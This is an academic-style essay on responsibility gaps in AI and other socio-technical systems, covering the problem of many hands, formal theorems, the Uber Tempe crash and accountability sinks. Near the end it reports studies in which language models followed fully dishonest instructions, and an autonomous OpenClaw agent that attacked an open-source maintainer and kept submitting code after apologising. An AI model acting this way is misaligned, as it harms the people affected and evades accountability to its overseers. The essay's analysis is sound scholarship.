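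A socio-technical system has a control gap when no one has the control over it that someone ought to have. An investigation into blame starts after someone has been hurt, but the hospital could have looked for a control gap before the woman arrived, by asking how many seriously ill patients were likely to score below 70 and who would check on them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that the people who build and regulate artificial agents have a duty to close such gaps. Builders and regulators can make the agent more responsive to moral reasons or give its operators meaningful human control, which is the ability to understand and correct what it does. They can also add safety barriers or restrict where the agent operates. In the hospital, a barrier could be as simple as a second check on anyone who has waited two hours.

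Much then depends on which risks are acceptable. Critics object that, on this account, a machine would be good enough as soon as it made fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may be higher, because we forgive some human failings that engineers could design out of a machine. Their reply answers the objection but leaves open where the standard lies and who should set it. For the hospital, the standard would have to account for both the patients whose risk the model underestimates and those who would wait longer if nurses had to answer more alarms.

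Veluwenkamp's more recent *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) again calls the existing concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The shift towards control is useful whether or not the older concept survives, because a dangerous system needs fixing even if no one is to blame for it. Questions about blame remain, however. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that when an artificial agent has a control gap, those who built or regulated it must have failed in their duty and are in principle to blame. This is plausible for one negligent manufacturer, but less so for the hospital, where the vendor, the integrator and the manager each made a defensible choice and the danger came from the combination. If none of them knew enough to see that danger, or had the authority to remove it, the hospital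 had a control gap and each of them has a good excuse. This difficulty can arise without learning machines, and Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap in AI comes down to older problems about many contributors and collective agents.

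## When many people contribute and none is responsible for the result

The problem of missing responsibility arose in large organisations well before it arose with learning machines. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the results. He called this the problem of many hands.

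Matthias's argument depends on a machine whose behaviour its makers cannot predict, but Thompson's problem can arise even when every component is predictable. Suppose the hospital replaced its triage model with a printed checklist that awards points for fever, pulse and blood pressure, so that anyone could work out a patient's score by hand. The woman with few of the usual signs would still score low, the manager would staff the shift for the usual number of high scores, and the nurse would take five hours to reach her. Nobody would have chosen that result, and perhaps nobody would have noticed that their separate decisions led to it.

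People often respond to such cases by blaming whoever is in charge, or by blaming everyone. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. The hospital's chief executive may never have heard of the alarm threshold, and blaming the whole staff treats the nurse as being as responsible as the manager who set her workload. Thompson prefers to ask, for each person separately, whether their conduct helped to cause the harm and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it.

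This approach applies to more people than it might seem to, because several common excuses fail. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, discusses the official who says that someone else would have done the same thing. If that excused one official, it would also excuse any replacement, and no one would be responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. Ignorance often fails as an excuse too, because Thompson requires only general foresight. An oil executive, for example, should know that strong incentives to finish quickly make safety lapses likely.

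Even so, Thompson thinks something remains unexplained. After an oil spill or a financial crisis, investigators may identify everyone who made a mistake and still find that the harm far exceeds what those mistakes together seem to account for. But this mismatch does not show that any blame is missing. A hiker who carelessly drops a match can burn down a forest, and few people would conclude that part of the blame belongs to nobody. A better test is a case where no contributor seems to be at fault.

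### A decision that most members rejected

Voting can produce such cases. Suppose a three-member committee decides whether the hospital should buy the triage model. The members vote on whether the model is accurate enough and on whether the night shift can answer its alarms. The hospital buys the model if a majority says yes to each question.

| | Accurate enough? | Alarms manageable? | Should the hospital buy it? |
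|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of the three members think the hospital should not buy the model, but the hospital buys it. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this a discursive dilemma. If the committee had voted directly on the purchase, it would have followed the majority's view, but it would also have accepted both premises and rejected the conclusion that follows from them.

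Member A supported the purchase and can answer for it, so somebody is still responsible. With a third question, there may be no such person. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) gives an example in which a committee invites a job candidate if majorities find her a good researcher, a good teacher and a reliable administrator. Each of the three members doubts a different quality, so every quality gets two votes out of three, and the committee invites someone all three wanted to turn down. If she turns out to be bad at the job, each member can truthfully say that they were against inviting her. Pettit argues that in a case like this no member is responsible for the decision.

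### What makes a contributor responsible

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees are less ready to excuse the members. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), they describe both Thompson's and Pettit's conclusions as too quick. Their later paper *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018) sets three conditions for holding a person responsible for an outcome:

1. The person can act intentionally, make plans and tell right from wrong.
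2. The person's conduct was a cause of the outcome, by the same test that Porter and colleagues suggest.
3. The person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

A responsibility void is an outcome of several people's actions for which none of them meets all three conditions. To meet the third condition, a person needs only an alternative that makes them less likely to help bring about the outcome, even if it does not guarantee a different result.

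All three members of the hiring committee meet these conditions if they were free to vote insincerely. Each cast votes the candidate needed, and any of them could have blocked her by voting no on every question. Pettit finds a responsibility void because he does not regard insincere voting as a reasonable option, whereas Braham and van Hees think it often is.

Whether committee members may vote tactically to prevent a bad decision probably depends on what the committee is for. Members of a hiring committee who foresee a bad appointment may be entitled to do so. But when a hospital asks an engineer whether a model is accurate, the engineer should not falsely say no just to stop a purchase. Honest engineers could therefore produce a responsibility void even under Braham and van Hees's conditions, unless they also had a chance to object once they saw the result. A member who noticed that everyone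 opposed the decision and said nothing could be responsible for keeping silent.

Voids also occur without committees. Two friends agree to meet but forget to settle whether they mean Grand Central Station or Café Central. They go to different places and miss each other. If the two places were equally likely, neither friend could have made a meeting more likely by choosing differently. The void here seems to be just bad luck, combined with their earlier carelessness in not naming a place. But Braham and van Hees warn against treating all coordination failures so lightly, and mention a sharecropping arrangement in India where such a failure may help keep farmers poor.

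In the triage case, the integrator could have set the alarm at 60, which would have made the woman's long wait less likely. The integrator is responsible if that was a reasonable alternative, but not if it would have swamped the nurses with alarms. Braham and van Hees do not define reasonableness, and to simplify their formal result they assume that every available alternative is reasonable. An inquiry into the hospital could use their account to organise its work, but it would still have to decide whether setting the alarm at 60 was reasonable, which is the question the parties are most likely to dispute.

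### Ruling out voids

Braham and van Hees show that choosing an organisation's rules so that someone is always responsible has a drawback they call fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a department must hire Ben, Alice or Charlie. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is tied, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, but not for the hiring of a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

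They prove that a decision procedure can exclude both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, defined as someone who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do. They would rather accept fragmentation than a dictator, though they admit that fragmentation makes blame hard to compare and can separate what people are responsible for from what they value. In the American presidential election of 2000, for example, George W. Bush won Florida and New Hampshire although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together had more votes there. On this account, Nader's voters in those states share responsibility for Bush's victory because voting for Gore would have been less likely to contribute to it. Yet most of Nader's voters were further from Bush politically than Gore's voters were.

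The theorem shows that under every procedure without a dictator, some combination of choices leads to a void or to fragmentation, but it doesn't show that such combinations are common. Fragmentation is also often what people want in a hospital. The vendor should answer for the model's error rate and the manager for the staffing, and neither needs to answer for both.

Duijf and Van De Putte consider the narrower case of committees that vote on criteria, as in the hiring example. On their definition, members are not responsible for a decision if their vote avoided it as well as any vote could, given that they did not know how the others would vote. They prove that responsibility voids cannot occur if each criterion always counts in the same direction, as when good teaching never counts against a candidate. This rules out voids in the hiring example, provided that members may vote insincerely.

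Voids can return when the criteria interact. Three experts advise a government on a farm policy that should go ahead only if it creates no inequality among farmers and produces a food surplus exactly when the country needs one. All three report that the policy would create no inequality but would produce a surplus that nobody needs, so the government drops it. None of the experts is responsible for this under the definition, because no other report was a safer way to avoid it. Denying that there would be a surplus might have saved the policy if the other two experts had disagreed about the surplus but agreed that the country did not need one. If they had instead agreed that the country did need one, the same denial would have led the government to drop the policy.

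Yet all three experts thought that the government should drop the policy, and it did. It is odd to say that none of them is responsible for a decision they all recommended. Under the definition, responsibility depends only on whether people could have done more to avoid a result, not on whether they supported it. The proof is sound, but this void seems to come from the definition rather than from a real absence of responsible people.

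### When nobody could have guaranteed a different result

Other formal work uses a stricter test, under which people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, illustrate this test with the launch of American Minuteman II missiles. The president must give the order, and two officers must then turn keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. But suppose an enemy attacks and the president decides not to retaliate. Nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate, since the president could not have guaranteed that both officers would turn their keys.

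There is a proof that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure always leaves someone responsible if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In an elected dictatorship, however the process unfolds, it reaches a point where one person could force either result. For example, a dean who can decide a question personally but hands it to a committee remains responsible for what the committee decides. The person with this power can differ from one course of events to another, so the condition is weaker than ordinary dictatorship.

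Changing the order in which people act can make someone responsible for the result. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team of one woman and two men that will be disqualified unless the woman and at least one of the men wear the same colour at the opening ceremony. If all three choose their costumes separately, nobody can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible if the team is disqualified. If the woman chooses last and knows what the men are wearing, she alone is responsible. If she chooses first, both men are responsible.

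However, having people decide in order does not always prevent a responsibility gap. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses and the state executes an innocent person. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused it, and after the board's refusal the governor had no power to grant it. Neither is responsible on the strict test, and the same would be true if the governor decided first and refused.

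Finding such gaps in a large system is also hard. A checker has to consider every combination of actions that ends badly and establish whether someone had an alternative that would have prevented the bad outcome, however those acting later responded. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is Π3-complete, so no method is likely to solve it quickly for all large systems, even when each agent acts only once and in a fixed order.

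Another of their papers, *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), proposes a way to close the remaining gaps. In one example, three factories each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish in a river. The factories decide in turn whether to dump their waste. If the first two hold back and the third dumps, the third is responsible, because it could have saved the fish. If the first holds back and the second dumps, neither the second nor the third could have guaranteed that the fish would live. But by holding back, the second could have ensured that someone would be responsible if the fish died. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. If the first factory dumps, it has third-order responsibility by the same reasoning. They prove that if each of *n* agents acts once in turn and the result is bad, at least one of them is responsible at order *n*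 or lower.

The idea fits some ordinary cases. If a conference paper gets no review because the chair never assigned a reviewer, the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer can be blamed. Thompson similarly proposes that large organisations appoint people to look for structural faults and recommend changes, so that someone is answerable if those faults later cause harm.

The first factory poured enough poison into a river to kill every fish in it, yet the strict test clears it of direct responsibility only because another factory might have done the same. Thompson rejects that excuse, which also benefits the board in the clemency case. Under Braham and van Hees's conditions, both would be responsible, since each helped to cause the harm and could easily have chosen not to. Many of the gaps in this literature therefore disappear once responsibility no longer requires the power to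 guarantee a different result. That power still matters in deciding who could have saved the fish, because no factory could have done so alone while the others remained free to dump.

### Blaming the group itself

In the discursive dilemma, the hiring committee reached a decision that followed from premises it accepted but that none of its members supported. Christian List and Philip Pettit draw another conclusion from this case, arguing that a group organised in this way can have judgements of its own and be an agent distinct from its members. Such a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options from the available evidence, and has enough control to act on that judgement. Pettit worries that if we excuse such groups, nobody will answer for some actions.

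A hospital could plausibly meet these requirements. Its board can read reports of missed infections, conclude that the alarm threshold is too high and order a change. If the hospital as a whole had the evidence and failed to act on it, blaming the hospital would make sense even if every employee had a good excuse.

The hospital, the vendor and the integrator do not together form an agent that can answer for the result. Contracts connect them, but they have no shared procedure for weighing evidence about patients or deciding what to do. A looser network would be even further from being such an agent. Suppose the purchasing agents of several hundred firms buy from one another, each following its own firm's instructions, and together they cause a shortage of some medicine. No part of the network collects evidence about the shortage, forms a judgement about it and directs the others to respond.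 Each firm may be an agent that can answer for its own purchases, but the problem of many hands then arises among firms instead of people.

Jiang and Naumov describe one way to define group responsibility without requiring a group agent. The responsible group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by acting together. If the first factory holds back and the other two dump, those two are jointly responsible. This definition identifies whose cooperation would have been enough, but the members may have had no way to reach an agreement, and each can blame the other.

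Thompson has doubts about relying on group responsibility, even when the group is well organised. If only the organisation is to blame, its members are either all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each of them did. Any punishment of the organisation also falls on its individual members. He does not object to fining organisations, and notes that a fine can compensate victims and deter carelessness whether or not the organisation is a moral agent, but he thinks individuals should be held responsible too.

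### The accountability horizon

The most ambitious formal result concerns groups of people and AI agents that influence one another. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that once the AI agents in such a group are autonomous enough, no acceptable division of responsibility exists. They treat responsibility for a type of outcome as a set of shares, one for each person or AI agent, and propose four axioms:

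1. Attributability: only those whose actions affect the probability of the outcome may have a share.
2. Foreseeability: nobody's share may exceed the probability of the outcome given that agent's action and what the agent knew at the time.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one share must reach some minimum size.
4. Completeness: the shares must add up to one.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that include both people and AI agents. For example, a diagnostic program sends its results to a program that recommends treatments, a physician reviews the recommendations, and the physician's findings go back to the diagnostic program. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers. The first is the probability that the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The second is the fraction of uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once the supervisor's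 beliefs are known. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in the loop.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's main lemma is that no member of the loop can foresee, with a probability above 1 − *a*, an outcome that the loop produces. By the foreseeability axiom, no member's share of responsibility can exceed 1 − *a*. Only members of the loop affect these outcomes, so nobody else can have a share. In a loop of *n* members, the shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), but completeness requires them to add up to one. They cannot when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the accountability horizon.

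In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If autonomy is 0.8, each member's share is at most 0.2 and the total is at most 0.6, so 0.4 of the responsibility belongs to nobody. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, better audits would help only if they reduced the agents' autonomy. This follows partly from how they define autonomy, since any tool that makes an agent's beliefs easier to infer counts as reducing it.

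None of the three worked examples exceeds the threshold. The medical loop has an autonomy of 0.175. A group of trading agents comes close, at 0.621, but exceeds the threshold only in a hypothetical version with an autonomy of 0.7. A set of programs that advise elected officials contains no loop, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also does not apply to the hospital's triage system, because the model has stopped learning and the nurse's decisions do not affect its scores. Yet that system is a clear example of harm that is hard to blame on anyone.

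### Why the proof fails

The lemma is the weak point. Its proof starts with a limit on how much information a member of the loop has about the outcome but concludes with a limit on how probable the outcome can be from that member's point of view, which is a different quantity. Suppose a loop of trading agents ends in a price crash 95 per cent of the time, almost regardless of what any member does. A trader who knows nothing about the agents' beliefs can still foresee a crash with 95 per cent confidence. Information measures how much an observation improves a forecast, and a forecast can be excellent without that improvement. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's overall probability as a separate term, but the lemma omits it.

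A simpler case shows that the lemma is wrong as stated. Suppose a loop will either harm a patient or not, and nobody outside it can affect the probability of harm. Then nobody outside it can affect the probability of no harm either, so the lemma covers both outcomes. With autonomy at 0.8, it limits the probability of each to 0.2 from any member's point of view, but the two probabilities must add up to one. The theorem depends on the lemma, so Tibebu and Shemtaga have not established their threshold.

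The foreseeability axiom causes problems even without AI. If a drunk driver has a one in a thousand chance of killing someone on the way home, and does, his share of responsibility can be no more than 0.001. If nobody else contributed, the other 0.999 belongs to no one. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the axiom with the legal idea that liability should reflect the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But after the crash, the probability that the drunk driver caused it may be close to one. The example also undermines their claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold, because they assume that the contributors' foreseeability values add up to at least one, which is often false for rare accidents.

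The completeness axiom can also be disputed. If two assassins shoot the same person at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal, the first assassin is no less guilty because of the second. Each can be fully responsible, so the shares would add up to two. The axiom suits compensation better than blame because the victim's loss is a fixed amount, although some courts can make each wrongdoer liable for all of it. Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that weakening the axiom, so that the shares need only add up to some fraction of one, raises the threshold without removing it. This addresses the objection that some responsibility may acceptably go unassigned, but not the objection that responsibility does not come in shares of a fixed total.

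Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested their result on 3,000 simulated systems, each with five people and five AI agents. They set the levels of autonomy and the connections at random, then used their formulas to calculate the threshold and the unassigned responsibility. Some responsibility was unassigned in every system above the threshold and in none below it. But they calculate the unassigned part as 1 − *n*(1 − *a*), which is positive exactly when *a* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, so the formula guarantees this result. They say that the simulations check only the model's internal consistency. A test of the lemma would have to let simulated agents interact, ask each one to forecast the outcome, and compare the forecasts with the supposed limit.

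## Blame that falls on people who lacked control

After a serious accident, the police, an employer or the press often blame someone before anyone has worked out who deserves it, and they tend to choose whoever was nearest to the machine. This makes responsibility gaps hard to recognise, because an accident that is nobody's fault can look much like one whose culprit went unnoticed.

### Three situations that look alike

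Suppose the hospital tells the woman's family only that "the system" failed her. There may be a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame. Someone may instead deserve blame, but poor records hide them or an employer shields them. Or the hospital may have blamed the wrong person, perhaps by dismissing the nurse.

To tell these situations apart, it helps to ask who is taking the blame and whether an inquiry with complete records and truthful witnesses would find anyone who did wrong while meeting the control and knowledge conditions. If the inquiry would find nobody, there is a gap, or perhaps an accident. If it would find someone who is taking no blame, that person is hidden or shielded. If it would clear the person taking the blame, the blame is misplaced. These situations can overlap, since a company can shield a manager by dismissing a nurse.

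In the hospital case so far, the inquiry would probably find nobody to blame, so dismissing the nurse would be unfair and would hide the responsibility gap. The manager would deserve some blame, however, if a doctor had emailed her a month earlier to warn that two patients with serious infections had scored in the 60s, and she had never replied. She would have known of the danger and could have arranged a second check on patients with long waits. The family would hear the same statement about "the system" in either case, and only the email would show that the manager was partly to blame.

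The test cannot determine what counts as doing wrong. If the manager had replied that she had no staff for second checks, people could still disagree about whether she should have pressed for more staff.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the title term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the technology's reputation, at the operator's expense.

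One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Newspapers reported that human error was mainly to blame. It later emerged that a pipe had been clogging for weeks and that managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix it.

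Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news coverage nevertheless concentrated on the pilots.

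Not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when the manufacturer's fault was already established. She expects moral crumple zones mostly immediately after highly publicised accidents.

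Her evidence comes largely from news coverage of a few famous accidents, so it does not show how common such zones are. Limited control also does not always remove blame. The Air France pilots had enough time to recover from the stall, and the official French report listed their responses among the causes, along with the equipment and their training. The cases do show that "human error" in headlines usually refers to mistakes by operators rather than designers.

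### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, alone in the car, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that Vasquez might face charges.

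The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
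| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision but holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. It had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off in self-driving mode. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

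Vasquez had a clear view, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. According to records, her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving and 23 times in the last three minutes. But her lawyers later said that the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, as reported in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

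The investigators also found serious failings at Uber. The company had no safety division, and about five months before the crash it had stopped putting a second employee in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras facing the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones in the year before the crash, so it knew that some drivers did not watch the road. Research has long shown that people who monitor reliable machines stop paying close attention, and the NTSB concluded that Uber had not taken adequate precautions against this "automation complacency".

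The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did among the contributing factors. By regulation, the board's investigations do not assign blame, though readers can easily take "probable cause" to mean blame. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company's role. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019), he calls the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that did not put safety first.

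Only Vasquez faced prosecution. Sheila Polk, the attorney of a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor had previously worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one employee in the car.

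Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone. If her attention had lapsed for six seconds while she was trying to watch the road, blaming her would have punished a human weakness that Uber should have planned for. Streaming a programme while driving a test car is different, because she knew what her job was and could easily have chosen not to do it. But she had no control over the software, the disabled brakes or the decision to send her out alone.

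By the test above, an inquiry with complete records would clearly find Vasquez at fault. It might also find that people at Uber knew drivers were using phones and still removed the second employee, in which case the criminal process left them shielded. But the NTSB report describes the company's decisions without showing what any particular manager knew. Different people, each with a partial view, may have handled the risk assessment, the staffing and the brake settings, which would make Uber itself a case of many hands. Polk's letter does not help decide between these possibilities.

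### How people divide blame between humans and machines

Experiments suggest that the reaction to Vasquez was typical. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Both made mistakes in the Tempe crash, where the software misread what was in the road and Vasquez was not watching the road. The researchers warn that juries may therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to make these cars safe.

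In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022) found that participants blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash. This suggests that people don't blame drivers only because they overestimate what a driver can do. The finding is closer to Elish's idea than the earlier result, because these participants knew that the driver had reduced control.

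Both experiments used written scenarios, and people who have heard weeks of evidence may judge differently. The experiments also measured whom people blame, which does not settle whom they ought to blame. But if the tendency is real, people will blame a human who is put in charge of a machine whether or not that person can intervene, which matters for laws that require human oversight of AI.

### Gaps that someone has built

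In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability. The first is the problem of many hands. The others are that people treat bugs as unfortunate technical errors for which nobody answers, that they blame the computer, and that companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for what it does. Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example of many hands, because so many programmers and executives had worked on it that the responsibility of key individuals was obscured. The public blamed the manufacturer and not the technicians, but that did not reveal who inside the company was at fault.

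These barriers mostly hide or shield people who may deserve blame, and do not show that nobody deserves it. The same is true of what Dan Davies calls an accountability sink in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), a rule book, procedure or computer system that absorbs blame and separates the people who suffer from a decision from those who could change it. Suppose the woman's family complains to the nurse, who says the software sets the order of the list. The vendor's helpline staff say the hospital approved the alarm threshold, and the hospital's complaints form covers only the conduct of staff. Everyone has given a true answer, but the complaint never reaches anyone who could change the threshold. Davies also sees this as a practical failure, because the organisation loses the information it needs to correct its mistakes.

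Some critics go further and say that companies build or maintain such arrangements because they benefit from them. Nguyen and colleagues cite Vesa and Tienari (2022), who argue that organisations present AI as objective and free of human influence in order to escape the consequences of using it. One of the experts they interviewed called this "accountability washing".

A company may benefit from an arrangement that it created for other reasons. Uber may have escaped prosecution partly because a human sat in the driver's seat, but the evidence suggests that it removed the second employee to run more cars, not to leave the remaining one with the blame. Better evidence of an intent to avoid blame would be a record of managers rejecting a cheap way to trace decisions because they did not want anyone to trace them. In that case there would be no responsibility gap, because managers who knowingly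 arrange for nobody to be answerable control that choice and know what it may lead to, so they can deserve blame for it.

People may also use machines to distance themselves from their own wrongdoing. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants earned more money for reporting higher die rolls, so they could profit by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and around 75 per cent were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules about what to report. When they instead set the machine a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, 12 to 16 per cent chose complete honesty.

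This is probably because choosing "profit" feels less like lying than writing down a false number. The participants who chose it still controlled the setting and could foresee its effect, so they were as responsible for the cheating as if they had reported the numbers themselves. The researchers also found that language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. Those models are several generations old and the stakes were small, so the exact rates may not carry over to a company that tells a current AI agent to maximise sales, but the effect of vague goals on the people who set them depends less on the model.

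### Is accountability ever impossible?

Nguyen and colleagues, whose study of OpenClaw appeared earlier, think it is too optimistic to talk of barriers to accountability. They argue that some arrangements of people, machines and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", which they call constitutive unaccountability.

The researchers searched a database, which returned 472 publications, and kept 15 papers after screening and following up citations. They labelled 315 passages by the obstacle each described, then did the same for 248 passages from their interviews. Thirteen interviewees had technical backgrounds, seven had legal backgrounds, and seven had both social and technical expertise. One researcher coded the interviews and the others reviewed the results. The resulting conditions include opaque software, unclear regulation and people who are formally responsible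 but have no authority to intervene. Two conditions came only from the interviews, and one of these is that practitioners are often unaware of the standards that apply to them.

The researchers turned each of the 20 conditions into a question and answered it for OpenClaw, using its documentation, a security analysis and an account by the maintainer whom the OpenClaw agent had attacked. The three conditions they did not find were people deferring to the AI's judgement, developers claiming that the system was too complex to govern, and commercial pressure. The maintainer, who worked on the widely used Python library matplotlib, estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent posted an apology and immediately went on submitting code to other projects.

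A study of this kind can produce a useful checklist of what experts believe gets in the way of accountability, but it cannot show how common the obstacles are or that they are insurmountable. The number of passages about an obstacle reflects how often people mentioned it in interviews originally conducted for a different project. The score of 17 is also less striking than it sounds, because three of the questions ask whether the AI is a legal person, has the characteristics of a natural person, and can understand and learn from consequences. The researchers' reasoning would give the same answers for any current AI system, including one whose owner is well known and fully insured. They acknowledge that OpenClaw's unusual autonomy may also have raised the score.

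"Regardless of effort" holds only in a narrow sense. Nguyen and colleagues explain that no effort can achieve accountability while the arrangement persists. That is true by definition if the arrangement is one in which nobody can answer for failures, but reformers want to change the arrangement. The researchers place the conditions on a scale by how hard they are to fix. Existing measures, such as naming a person who answers for a system's failures, can fix some of them. Most would need new rules or incentives. No reform could remove those at the far end. They give the example that an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse.

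That is a good reason not to hold an AI system accountable, but people can still hold its operator accountable. The OpenClaw agent's operator stayed hidden for more than a week because the agent was unregistered. A registration requirement could have given the maintainer someone to question on the first day.

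## What it takes to steer a system made of many parts

Someone people can identify and question may still be unable to change what a system does. A toy system with a single number shows why steering requires knowing the present state, having the authority to change it and predicting what a change will do.

### A deviation that doubles

Let *x* be how far some quantity has drifted from its target. The deviation doubles at every step unless a correction *u*, which can be positive or negative, offsets it:

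next *x* = 2*x* + *u*

A component that observes *x* and sets *u* can choose *u* = −2*x*, which removes the deviation in one step. Suppose instead that one component can only observe *x* and another can only set *u*. The second component has to follow a timetable of corrections drawn up in advance. A timetable designed for a starting deviation of 1 contains a single correction of −2, made at the first step. If the deviation is really 1.1, that correction leaves 0.2, which doubles at each step and exceeds 100 by the tenth. No other timetable is safer, because the difference between the results of two possible starting deviations doubles at each step whatever corrections the timetable contains. A link between the components solves the problem, since the first can report *x* and the second can apply −2*x*.

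Now suppose each report arrives one step late. The acting component might allow for this by assuming that the deviation has doubled since the reading, and so apply a correction of −4 times the reading. Starting from 1, the deviation reaches 2 before any report arrives, and the first correction brings it to 0. But the next report still gives the deviation as 2, so the component applies a correction of −8. The deviation goes to −8, then −16, 0 and 64.

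Choosing a multiple other than −4 does not help. If the correction is *k* times the old reading, the deviation changes over time like the powers of the two solutions of λ² = 2λ + *k*. These solutions always add up to 2, so they cannot both be smaller than 1 in size, and the deviation never dies away. A component can do better if it stores its last correction. It doubles the old reading and adds that correction to get the present deviation, then applies −2 times the result. When the late report of 2 arrives, just after the component has applied −4, it calculates that the deviation is now 0 and does nothing.

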